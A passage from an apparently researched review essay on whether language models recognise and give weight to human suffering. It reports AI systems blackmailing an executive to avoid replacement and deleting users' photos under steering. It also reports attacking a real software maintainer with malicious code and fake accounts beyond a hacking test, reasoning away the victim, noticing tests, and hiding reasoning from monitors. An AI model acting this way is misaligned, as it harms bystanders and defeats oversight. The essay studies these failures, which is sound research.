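The score along the pain direction was higher for harm to the model than for the user's suffering in all 25 models. It was lowest, at −1.43, when users described physical pain such as a migraine or a kidney stone. The score should have risen if models represented users' pain by re-using a representation of their own pain, as the shared-representation hypothesis proposes for people.

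When users were in distress, the models' activity along the fear, negative-emotion and sadness directions rose well above neutral levels. This is good evidence that the models' activity distinguishes a suffering user from an ordinary one, but weaker evidence about how they represent pain in particular.

The two sets of conversations differed in content as well as in who was hurt, which could confound the comparison, since insults and kidney stones are very different topics. Tagliabue and colleagues therefore rewrote some of the insults so that users aimed them at themselves, changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot", for example. The score for anger and insults fell from +0.58 to +0.12 though the wording was nearly the same, so who is being hurt does affect the score.

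But the direction may track the pain of whoever speaks next rather than the model's own. Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge this, and their further tests suggest it. When they swapped the roles, so that the assistant spoke every line and the user was about to answer, harm to the user scored +0.46 and the assistant's suffering −0.52. The pattern also held when they told the models to be a nurse, Marie Curie or a talking teapot. So if the next speaker is about to comfort somebody with a kidney stone, a low score may mean only that this speaker is not the one in pain.

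### What steering towards pain did

When Tagliabue and colleagues added the pain direction to models completing neutral sentences about drawers and forms, the models began to write about being trapped, worthless or a failure, and rarely mentioned a body.

The researchers then gave three models from the Qwen 2.5 family a choice of two buttons. Some of the harmful buttons came with a promise to relieve the model's pain. Without steering, the two larger models chose these in 0–4% of trials. With it, they chose them in 25–71%, depending on the harm. In a follow-up with the 32-billion-parameter model, the buttons offered no relief, so the model gained nothing by choosing the harmful one. It still made these choices:

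| Harmful choice | Harmless alternative | Pain | Sadness | Fear | Random direction | No steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the user's photos | Do nothing | 75% | 59% | 3% | 13% | 0% |
| Erase the user's photos | Switch on a lamp | 83% | 10% | 7% | 8% | 0% |
| Erase the user's photos | Erase the user's spam | 94% | 61% | 16% | 19% | 0% |
| Erase its own internal numbers | Switch on a lamp | 88% | 36% | 15% | 15% | 1% |

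The photos were of the user's children. The steered model answered factual questions as accurately as before, so the steering had not simply impaired it overall.

The steered models protected the user's photos far less than before, and did no better at protecting themselves. These results count against the idea that something like pain would by itself make a system care about others.

These results don't show that the models wanted to do harm. When asked which button would be better to press and which would be worse, the steered model named the harmful one in answer to both questions on 52% of prompts. Steering seems to have drawn it to the harmful option regardless of the question. Steering also made the model less likely to seek relief. Given one button that would relieve its pain with no drawback and another that did nothing, it chose relief 56% of the time, compared with 86% without steering.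 This makes it unlikely that the steered state works as pain usually does in animals.

The effect also depended on how strongly the researchers steered the model. At half the strength, most choices barely changed, and at one and a half times the strength, they depended on which button the researchers listed first. The model never chose to delete the photos in 140 conversations where users had mistreated it but nobody had steered it. Results from strong steering may therefore be weak evidence of how the direction works in ordinary use.

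The results also do not rule out that past pain helps people to care. A woman who remembers how it felt to break her arm may therefore sympathise with a stranger who breaks his. Steering imposes a state at the moment of choice and gives the model no such memories. Being in pain at the time may not make people kinder either, since Galli's patients with chronic pain reported less empathic concern than healthy people.

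Removing the pain direction would be a closer parallel to congenital insensitivity. Tagliabue and colleagues tried this, and the replies of 24 of the 25 models stayed essentially the same. But they used only conversations in which users mistreated the models, so they did not test whether the models could still recognise a user's pain.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied a larger commercial model, the company's own Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, averaged its activity over the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions.

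The resulting directions responded to situations as well as to emotion words. For example, a message from a user whose dog had died that morning activated the "sad" direction, though it named no emotion. The model also represented which person felt which emotion. When a text described one person as calm and another as upset, a later reference to "her" reactivated the direction for that person's emotion.

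Sofroniew and colleagues found one set of directions for the emotions of whoever is speaking in a conversation and another, nearly unrelated set for the emotions of the other speaker. Both sets worked the same way whether the speaker was the user or the assistant. This may help explain the low scores for users' pain in *The Pain Axis*. A direction built mainly to capture the speaker's own pain could miss the other speaker's pain even if the model represented it well in a different direction.

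Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for signs of a caring response. Just before the model replied, activity along its "loving" direction rose in all eight test conversations, including one with a user who had just lost a job after 15 years and one with a user who had learned that honey never spoils. The rise seems to reflect general friendliness more than concern for someone in need.

Steering the model along the emotion directions changed its behaviour. In one test, an early version of the model received information that a company was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials without steering, in 72% when steered towards "desperate", and in none when steered towards "calm". In another example, a user said that their paintings predicted disasters and that they were now scared to paint any. The unsteered model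 politely explained why this was probably coincidence, but the model steered towards "loving" called the paintings a gift. This warmth differs from moral concern because it soothed the user while confirming a frightening delusion.

Sofroniew and colleagues call such patterns "functional emotions", but say that these don't imply any subjective experience. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think even this term claims too much. They argue that emotions help people interpret situations but also reorganise how people respond. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares a person to flee, and these changes last for a while. They see no such reorganisation in Claude and conclude that it has learned to represent emotional concepts. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) also treats the evidence as being about emotion concepts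 rather than complete artificial emotions.

Goldenberg and Gross are probably right that the experiments don't show a lasting change in how the model processes everything else, though they argue this from the model's design and ran no tests. But their objection does little to weaken the case that models can detect suffering, because detecting it may require only a concept of suffering.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) raises a more serious problem for the claim that the model represents emotions and not just the words that go with them. It represented each text as the average of fixed lists of numbers for its words, without using a language model. These averages still predicted the emotion in online comments, and did almost as well after every comment containing an emotion word or a synonym was removed. Words such as "arrest" and "divorce" often appear near "desperate", so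 a method can detect desperation from which words tend to appear together.

Tagliabue and colleagues ran a similar check. Averaged word lists separated pain sentences from controls fairly well, but did not reproduce the large gap between harm to the model and users' suffering. So word associations can explain much of models' success at detecting that a text is about pain, but not how models track who is hurt.

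### From the user's feeling to the reply

A model might represent a user's distress without using that information when it writes. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, traced emotional information through a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Using its internal activity, they correctly identified which of ten emotions a description concerned in 63.6% of cases, compared with 54.6% for a method that only counted words and 10% for guessing.

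While writing its reply, the model gave the emotional parts of the user's message 1.89 times as much attention per token (a word or piece of a word) as the rest. Attention is how much the model draws on each earlier part of the text. The model's activity was less similar to the direction for the user's emotion during the reply (0.125) than during the message (0.239). The similarity fell in 77% of the 200 examples. It fell most for furious users and rose slightly for grateful ones.

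This drop isn't necessarily a failure, since a good reply to a furious person usually isn't furious. Bollepally and colleagues accept that the model may have been soothing the user, or may just tend to use cheerful language. Their measure can't distinguish the two because it tracks whether the reply matches the user's emotion, not whether it helps. Some of the messages also showed little sign of the user's emotion. One user labelled "furious" had written only about spending five hours baking a cake.

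The model's activity indicated the strength of a feeling much less reliably than the kind of feeling. It distinguished lonely people from furious ones 98.8% of the time, but afraid people from terrified ones only 60.3% of the time, which is slightly worse than counting words and not far above chance (50%). The people who wrote the descriptions may have used "afraid" and "terrified" loosely, in which case no method could do much better. The study is also correlational, and it covers only one small model, so larger models may distinguish degrees of fear better.

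### Asking a model how it feels

Another approach is to give models the tests that psychologists give to people. Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, tested 11 models between June and November 2024. On a multiple-choice test of which emotion a situation would cause, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 80% right, against 71% for psychology students. It did worse than students at recognising fear from photographs of eyes (50% against 67%). Three models got perfect scores for explaining white lies, double bluffs and similar episodes in short stories, but this is less impressive because the comparison was with children, and the best human group were British eight-year-olds. These models are now old, so their mistakes are a poor guide to current ones, but the tests show that models could already do well at cognitive empathy when asked a clear question.

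Williams and Rosman measured affective empathy with the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, in which people rate how often statements about their feelings are true of them. The models scored between 0 and 14 out of 64, while students averaged about 44. Williams and Rosman conclude that models have high cognitive empathy and low affective empathy.

The second half of this conclusion doesn't follow, because the questionnaire relies on people's reports of their feelings, and a model's report may only reflect how its developers trained it to talk about itself. When Tagliabue and colleagues asked a Qwen model about its own state, it denied having feelings in all eight answers. After they trained it on 1,684 examples to stop such denials, it made none. The training presumably changed how the model described itself without giving it feelings, so the earlier denials are no evidence that it lacked them.

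The scores are also odd. Agreement counts against empathy on half of the questionnaire's 16 statements, so answering "never" to all 16 would give a score of 32. Five of the models scored 0, which requires the strongest possible agreement with every unfeeling statement. Some of the models may have failed to give usable answers.

Models' descriptions of themselves do not reliably predict what they do either. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote a questionnaire about habits that language models have, such as adding unnecessary disclaimers. The models answered consistently, but their answers had an average correlation of only 0.09 with how people rated their behaviour. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also found that self-reports did not predict well what models did in closely matched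 situations. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) argues that self-reports and behaviour can agree under some conditions. One possible reason is that the model's answers are still in the conversation when it acts, so it may just be staying consistent with them.

### Suffering that does not show

People with congenital insensitivity to pain underestimated other people's pain mainly in video clips where the victims showed no distress. A model that learned about pain from text might have the same weakness, because people in pain often don't write that they are.

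*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test. Nine models from 2025 answered questions about emotions that people showed openly and emotions that they hid, and all nine did worse on the hidden ones. In English, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 60% to 32%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model on hidden emotions, reached only 38%. The drop was smaller in Chinese, where GPT-5 fell from 67% to 58%. Hidden feelings may depend on cultural cues that are harder to follow in translation.

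The questions were about hidden emotions in general, not pain in particular. In one, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature, and the colleague asks him whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models answered that the colleague felt wronged, but the correct answer was dislike or dissatisfaction, so if anything they overestimated how hurt the colleague was.

The models also tended to overestimate how serious a psychological crisis was. Several gave a raised risk rating to a user who was frustrated with work but looking forward to a holiday. This is the opposite of the patients' mistake, and may come from training models to be cautious. Overestimating is probably safer on a crisis line, but a system that rates too many cases as emergencies would be bad at deciding whom to help first.

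Sofroniew and colleagues ran a different kind of test, in which a user says they feel great, have just taken some Tylenol (paracetamol) and want more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000, activation along Claude's "terrified" direction rose, most sharply just before the reply. The user showed no distress and only one digit had changed, so the model must have combined the number with information about the drug. It is hard to see how an average of word associations could do that. But the danger of an overdose is well documented, so the model could have learned about it from text. The user was also not yet in pain, so the test concerned future harm rather than present suffering.

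In another experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues trained a program to identify a character's emotion from Claude's activity during dialogues. It chose the right emotion out of 15 in 76% of cases where the character was hiding it, and in 39% where the character was talking about something neutral. An introduction had described how each character felt, so the experiment tested whether Claude kept track of a feeling more than whether it noticed one. This makes it hard to compare the figures with those of Lv and colleagues, though they look better. Sofroniew and colleagues also distrust the result because, in ordinary documents, the program picked out passages with little emotional content.

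Other research on concealed feelings is still at an early stage. *Beyond Multimodal Emotion Conflict* (2026) points out that most programs that read emotions from several sources, such as words and faces, treat a mismatch as conflicting information without checking whether the person is hiding something. It proposes a new set of recordings for studying concealment. To compare models more directly with the patients, researchers could show the models Danziger's clips of accidents, along with written descriptions of the same accidents, and compare the models' ratings with those of people who have had similar injuries.

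### Detecting suffering and feeling it

Detecting suffering and estimating its severity are the first two steps toward helping, and the evidence that language models can do the first is much better. Models can tell that someone is suffering when the person says so or describes a plainly distressing event, and they can keep track of who is suffering. They have more trouble when people hide their feelings. Claude's activity reflected the size of an overdose, but other models overrated the severity of crises, and a small one barely distinguished fear from terror. None of these studies compared a model's estimate with how much pain a particular person was in.

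Better estimates wouldn't show that a model feels anything, because training encourages a model to represent suffering whether or not it feels any. Someone in agony writes differently from someone with a mild headache, so a model that keeps track of pain will predict their words more accurately. Steering shows that a representation affects what the model writes, but an unfelt representation could do that too.

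Brain activity alone can't show whether someone feels pain either. Salomons's two patients had normal activity in the "pain matrix", and researchers knew they felt no pain only because the patients said so. Researchers can't rely on such reports from a language model, because a little extra training can reverse them.

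## Whether language models give suffering weight when they act

A language model can describe a harm correctly and still cause it. For example, a model that manages accounts for an energy company might explain very well why an elderly customer would suffer if the company cut off her heating in January, then cut it off when it reaches her name on a list of late payers. To find out whether a model gives suffering weight, researchers therefore have to check whether its choices change when someone could be hurt.

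### Making a model callous

If recognising suffering and holding back from causing it are separate in a model, researchers should be able to change one without much affecting the other. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried this in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, using questionnaires about the Dark Triad traits: psychopathy, narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement) and Machiavellianism (a habit of strategic manipulation).

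They fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, training each one a little further on new examples. Every example paired a questionnaire statement with the answer someone with an extreme form of the trait would give, either "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". The Machiavellian set had only 36 statements. The psychopathy set had 64, but OpenAI's models got 44 because the other 20 broke the company's usage policies.

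The models then answered different questionnaires. Those trained on the psychopathy statements rated their ability to read emotions at 3.84 out of 5, slightly above the original models' 3.62. But their answers suggested much more pleasure in other people's pain. Their score on this scale, where lower scores mean more pleasure, was 2.89, compared with 4.64 for the original models.

They also endorsed harm in moral dilemmas more often than the original models did. They endorsed it 50.2% of the time when it would do too little good to justify it, compared with 22.3% for the originals, and 70.6% of the time when it would do a lot of good, compared with 49.6%.

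These averages imply that the models' sensitivity to consequences fell only from 0.27 to 0.20, while their sensitivity to norms fell from 0.69 to 0.37. These estimates use the CNI model, which is also used for people's answers to dilemmas, and ignore the preference for inaction. They suggest that the training mostly weakened the models' resistance to doing harm and did not make them care more about the greater good. Psychopathy in people is associated with a similar pattern.

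The models matched human antisocial profiles less closely than Lulla and colleagues concluded. In the 318 people they also tested, the best predictors of psychopathy were sex, age and two measures of affective empathy. Answers to the dilemmas were not among these predictors, perhaps because they added little to the other measures, yet these answers changed a great deal in the models. The models trained on psychopathy statements also scored higher for Machiavellianism (3.96) than for psychopathy (3.58), which suggests that the training produced a generally nasty character rather than a specifically psychopathic one.

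Berg and Lulla (2026), in *Exploitation Without Deception*, made a Llama model more callous by steering it, without further training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that splits a model's activity into many directions, each ideally standing for one idea. The model responded to 140 questionnaire statements, once as a manipulative character and once as a kind one. They then picked three directions that differed strongly between the two characters, labelled manipulation, disregard for society's expectations, and acting without consequences.

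When Berg and Lulla steered the model along all three, its callousness score rose from 1.77 to 3.73 out of 5, while its score for reading emotions fell only from 3.92 to 3.50. The model also became more willing to report a colleague's mistake for its own advantage and to take credit for a team's work, but it still refused to hide a car's defect from a buyer. Berg and Lulla suggest that safety training may protect honesty more strongly than kindness.

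Both experiments suggest that a model can become much more callous while keeping most of its knowledge of what people feel. However, the scores for reading emotions came from the model's descriptions of its own ability, and models' descriptions of themselves are a poor guide to what they do. For example, when Berg and Lulla chose directions by searching for labels such as "narcissistic", steering changed how the model described itself but not what it chose in everyday situations. A more convincing experiment would give the callous model a test with right and wrong answers, such as the questions about hidden emotions that Lv and colleagues used.

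The steering results on dilemmas are even less convincing. Steering the model towards callousness raised its endorsement of unjustified harm from 20% to 48%, but steering it towards kindness also raised it, to 40%. Much of the increase may therefore come from disturbing the model, regardless of direction. No condition steered the model equally hard in a random direction, which would have tested this.

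Berg and Lulla's headline effect of 10.62 standard deviations is also less dramatic than it sounds. The standard deviation was tiny because they ran the same model five times and got almost the same answers each time. The average answer about everyday situations moved by 0.77 points on a five-point scale.

Neither experiment shows that callousness works the same way in models as it does in people. Callous people seem to have weaker brain responses, and sometimes weaker bodily responses, when they see someone else in pain. The models were trained on a great deal of text about callous people and may have been imitating one.

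### An attack on a stranger

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, saw Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 try to harm people outside a test. The test was a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left the model's access to the real internet on and its safeguards against hacking off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

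In the worst case, the model tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had no connection to the exercise. It also created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this mistake explained the attack. During long tasks, models work from a summary of what they have done so far. They took the model's summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real, unconnected person and that the internet was real. They let the model continue in a simulation, where it could harm nobody. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would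 hurt anyone.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 additions.

This gap is much clearer than the one between judgement and choice that Tassy and colleagues reported in callous students. It may also be a different kind of gap. Someone who says that an act is wrong while doing it has the verdict in mind. Mythos 5 gave its verdict only when the researchers asked for it, which they didn't do while it was working on the task. The written reasoning mentioned harm to real people in 11% to 57% of attacks, depending on the model tested. In many of the other attacks, the question of whether the act was wrong may never have come up.

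When Mythos 5 did consider whether the maintainer was real, it often found reasons to dismiss the concern. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the software project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but human programmers who use Claude have such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Claude models did, so poor reasoning ability doesn't explain them well. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

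That makes it hard to say which of the four steps from suffering to help went wrong. The model may have failed to detect a potential victim because it assumed nobody was there, or it may have given the victim too little weight and would have attacked anyway. The two failures can also reinforce each other, since a model that gives strangers little weight has little reason to check whether they exist.

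One further result suggests that the weight the model gave to suffering was at least part of the problem. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 pieces of evidence about the victim, Mythos 5 attacked in only 3 of 25 samples, though Järviniemi and colleagues find it worrying that it attacked at all. The evidence alone had stopped none of the attacks. In this scenario, at least, the model seems to have treated an instruction as a much stronger reason not to attack than harm to a stranger.

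Six of the seven models in this experiment, including Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that doing so would cause real harm. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models.

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking exercises. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it did not:

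| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the exercise or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the exercise or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the exercise or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the exercise or harmful |
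| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the exercise or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less. GPT-5.5 also scored 0%, but this is less reassuring, because a model that stops because of practical obstacles might attack without them. Among OpenAI's models, the more capable ones attacked more.

The newer Claude models may behave better in general, or only when they suspect a test of their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend). They suspected such a test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it took the victims to be fictional, although they were still off limits under its instructions.

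The last column of the table also combines two reasons for stopping. A model that leaves a stranger alone because the stranger is outside the exercise is following a rule about its task, and might attack if the rules changed. Only a model that stops because the stranger would be hurt is giving weight to the harm.

This kind of evidence may become harder to collect because it depends on models writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore putting more effort into monitoring models' internal activity directly.

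### How much a life counts

The hacking exercises show whether a model holds back, but they don't measure how much weight it gives one person's suffering relative to another's. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure this in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They had models choose one outcome from each of many pairs, then calculated the set of values that best explained the choices.

The models' choices often gave lives unequal value. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose as if one life in Japan were worth roughly ten in the United States. If asked directly, it might deny preferring people from one country to people from another.

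Such a ratio can exaggerate how strong the preference is. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the value of saving N lives is a ln N + b, where ln is the natural logarithm, a is how strongly the model responds to the number of lives, and b depends on whose lives they are. Suppose b is 0.2 higher for one country than another, and a is the same for both. If a is 1, one life in the first country is worth 1.2 in the second, because ln 1.2 is about 0.2. If a is only 0.1, the same small preference makes one life worth 7.4. A model can therefore seem extremely biased against a country when its real fault is that it hardly distinguishes one death from seven. That would still be a serious fault in a system that decided whom to rescue.

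The forced choices may also create preferences that have little effect in other settings. A model that values everyone equally can show this only by choosing each side half the time, and any bias that skews its choices, such as one toward certain words, would look like a moral view.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, 2025) compared models' and people's responses to the same moral dilemmas and found that the models had a stronger preference for doing nothing. Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so reversing the wording could reverse their advice. Comparisons of models at different stages of training suggest that these biases come from the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot.

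A preference for doing nothing can easily be mistaken for concern. A model that always recommends inaction will advise against pushing the man in the footbridge dilemma, and so will seem to respect him, but it will also recommend inaction when someone could throw a rope to a drowning stranger. The models did give more altruistic answers than people in dilemmas about contributing to a common good, so they were not selfish in every way.

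Animals provide another test because people's treatment of them depends heavily on custom. In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Monika Jotautaitė and colleagues found that models reliably recognised statements that discriminated against animals because of their species, but rarely condemned them. The models often produced text that justified harm to farmed animals, but refused to justify harm to other animals. When they had to choose between saving one human and saving several animals, they chose the human more often than people did.

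A model may prefer a human and still give weight to suffering, since a human death may also destroy plans and leave a family grieving. Jotautaitė and colleagues suggest that models may give weight to mental capacities, because they showed no preference for humans when told that an animal's capacities were equal. The models' different treatment of farmed and other animals is harder to defend, since the fact that people eat pigs doesn't make pigs suffer less than dogs. The models seem to have learned from human writing to overlook the same suffering that people usually overlook.

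Companies have since replaced the models in these three studies, so the ratios and biases may have changed. All three studies also measured models' written answers to questions about suffering, and Mythos 5 shows how far such answers can differ from what a model does.

### Training on reasons

Developers can try to change how a model weighs harm by training it on examples of good conduct, or on explanations of why that conduct is good. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) compares these approaches at Anthropic. Its main test put Claude in fictional dilemmas where earlier models had sometimes behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to Anthropic's shorter post of the same name, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96% of the time, but no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards had done so.

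*Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, an unsigned summary of the research, reports that training a model on examples of good responses reduced its rate of blackmail from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to 3% when the same responses also included ethical deliberation.

Another experiment is better evidence that this training can carry over to unfamiliar situations. The researchers trained a model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. In the test, the model itself faced the dilemma and could do the harm. Its misconduct fell to about zero. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations worked about as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios like those in the test. Training on the test-like scenarios improved the model's score on that test but not on separate audits of its behaviour.

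Training models on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training them on documents about *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude to have. Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution that Claude may not always fit this description.

A model trained only on examples might learn a rule as narrow as "don't blackmail engineers". An explanation that blackmail is wrong because it frightens someone into acting against their interests also applies to using fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer. Kutasov's results can't show that the model has moral understanding in Hills's sense, because the training may only make it more likely to stop and deliberate. That would still be useful, since many of the attacks in AISI's experiments went ahead without any mention of harm.

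Claude Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer two months after Kutasov and colleagues published these results. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may have worked better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks, but they knew too little about the training to be sure. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote more generally that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

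These findings are compatible. The advice conversations and the blackmail test both present an obvious ethical problem, though they differ in who faces it. In the hacking exercise, the model had a technical problem to solve, and the maintainer was one detail among many. A model could learn to reason well about every situation that looks like a moral question and still fail to notice a moral question that comes up during another kind of task.

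Researchers could test this directly by giving a model long, ordinary tasks in which one shortcut would hurt somebody. They would mention the harm once, without comment, and vary how severe it was and how much extra work was needed to avoid it. If the model gives suffering weight, it should accept more work to prevent a broken leg than a bruise, even when nobody has asked it about either.

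## Is an AI system like a psychopath? The comparison and the designs it has inspired

Headlines have called AI systems psychopaths since at least 2018, and the label seems to fit a model that correctly describes a harm and then causes it. Nerantzi (2025), in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, asks what AI systems and psychopaths have in common.

According to Nerantzi, psychopaths and AI systems both lack moral emotions, such as guilt, remorse and compassion, but can still work out how to achieve their goals. Nerantzi limits the comparison to "subclinical" psychopaths and programs that choose whatever action best achieves a given goal. Subclinical psychopaths are callous and manipulative but not erratic or violent, and they often succeed in white-collar jobs. A program whose only goal is to win at chess could choose to blackmail its opponent if that would help it win.

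Jack Henry Abbott, a convict diagnosed with psychopathy, wrote that he knew a whole spectrum of emotions "only through words, reading, and in my immature imagination". Language models also learn about emotions from words, which is partly why it is tempting to compare them to psychopaths.

Nerantzi admits that the likeness isn't literal. People with psychopathy are conscious, and they could in principle feel guilt even if they don't. There isn't enough evidence that AI systems feel anything, so they may lack guilt because they have no feelings at all. People can also choose and revise their own goals, whereas AI systems pursue goals that somebody gave them.

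Nerantzi uses the comparison mainly to test whether people are consistent about responsibility. Courts hold people with psychopathy responsible for their crimes, but most scholars think an AI system can't be responsible, partly because it has no moral emotions. If missing emotions excuse the AI system, they should also count towards excusing the offender. Otherwise, there must be another reason to excuse the AI system, such as its inability to suffer punishment.

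### What the comparison can predict

This argument about responsibility doesn't show how AI systems will behave. People high in psychopathy are a poor guide to that behaviour because they have feelings and interests of their own. The prisoners in Decety's study responded strongly when they imagined their own fingers caught in a door, and a man who robs a stranger usually wants the money. A program that pursues an assigned goal is self-interested only if the goal concerns the program, so Nerantzi's description of both psychopaths and AI agents as self-interested doesn't fit every AI agent. A program whose goal is to reduce patients' pain would use the same unemotional calculation to help the patients.

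Other people can also influence a callous person through his own interests. Crable, in the University of Southern California article *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, points out that human sociopaths at least fear consequences for themselves. Threatening an AI system with shutdown might only encourage it to avoid detection.

Offenders high in psychopathy can also respond more normally to others' pain when researchers ask them to empathise, because they have feelings they can use to do so. A system that feels nothing would have to respond to the same request differently, such as by looking harder for signs of pain or giving them more weight.

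Developers also train AI systems to be helpful. They can adjust the connections in a model until it behaves kindly, which parents can't do with a callous child's brain. But being so easy to change also makes models easy to corrupt. Roshni Lulla, whose team made models callous with a few dozen questionnaire statements, told Crable that prompting models to be extremely kind works less well and leaves them "just kind of neutral".

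The comparison therefore supports only a narrow prediction, that a system may know something hurts and do it anyway, however sympathetic it sounds. Claude Mythos 5 has already done this. The comparison gives no reason to expect cruelty, greed or a wish to dominate, since these depend on what callous people want or enjoy. It also gives no way to predict how often a system will do harm. In the same simulated hacking exercises, Mythos 5 often attacked outsiders and Claude Opus 5.5 never did, though if lacking feelings makes a system a psychopath, the label presumably fits both equally well.

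Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, makes the stronger claim that only beings with a central nervous system can develop lasting ethical commitments. On this view, an AI system might act lovingly because it calculates that this serves its goals, but it could stop as soon as the calculation changed. This is a fair worry about a system that is kind only as a means to something else. But if a system's goal were people's welfare, it would continue to have a reason to be kind. A nervous system also does not guarantee ethical commitment, since callous people have one too.

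### Giving machines something to lose

Stewart thinks nobody could manufacture a central nervous system, but other researchers hope to build something that performs some of its functions. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue that current work on artificial empathy focuses on recognising emotions and performing sympathy, and so promotes sociopathic behaviour. They think AI must be vulnerable and fully empathic to protect human welfare.

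The idea of a vulnerable machine comes from *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (Man and Damasio, 2019). Homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps conditions such as its temperature within the range it needs to survive. Man and Damasio propose machines that regulate themselves in a similar way, with self-preservation as an overarching goal, and think such machines might come to care about what they do. In Crable's account of the design, certain internal variables would represent the machine's "health", which bad actions would upset and good actions would stabilise.

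In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested part of this idea in simulations inspired by capuchin monkeys that shared food through a mesh. In the simplest simulation, only one of two agents can reach the food, and at every step it either eats or passes food to its partner. A fed agent has a 10% chance of becoming hungry at each step, and the run ends if either agent stays hungry for ten steps in a row.

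The agent with the food learns by trial and error to reduce a quantity called its drive, which is high when it is hungry. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of this agent. One knew only its own hunger. Another could also observe its partner's hunger, which they call cognitive empathy. In a third version, which they call affective empathy, the partner's hunger raised the agent's own drive:

D = D(own) + 0.5 × D(partner)

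The fourth version had both kinds of empathy. Only the two versions with a shared drive kept both agents fed. The agent that only observed its partner's hunger did little better than the one that knew nothing about it. The agent with a shared drive but no view of its partner passed food often and indiscriminately, while the agent with both passed it more selectively, when the partner was hungry.

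The arithmetic makes this result almost inevitable. Yoshida and Man set the drive at about 3.00 for a hungry agent and 0.05 for a fed one. Suppose that the agent with the food is fed and its partner is hungry. Looking one step ahead, its expected drive is:

| | Eat | Pass the food |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own hunger counts | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Its partner's hunger counts half | 1.55 | 0.37 |

The agent does best when its drive is lowest, so it eats in the first case and shares in the second. In the first case, seeing the partner's hunger makes no difference because the agent isn't trying to reduce that hunger.

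Vulnerability alone did not make the agents help. The selfish agents were as vulnerable to hunger as the others, yet they let their partners starve. Agents helped when the formula guiding them gave some weight to their partner's hunger. Yoshida and Man call this affective empathy, but it is a number in a formula, and nothing suggests that the program felt anything. They did not test an agent with no needs of its own whose only aim was to keep its partner fed. Such an agent would presumably pass the food every time, which would suggest that a machine can help without being vulnerable.

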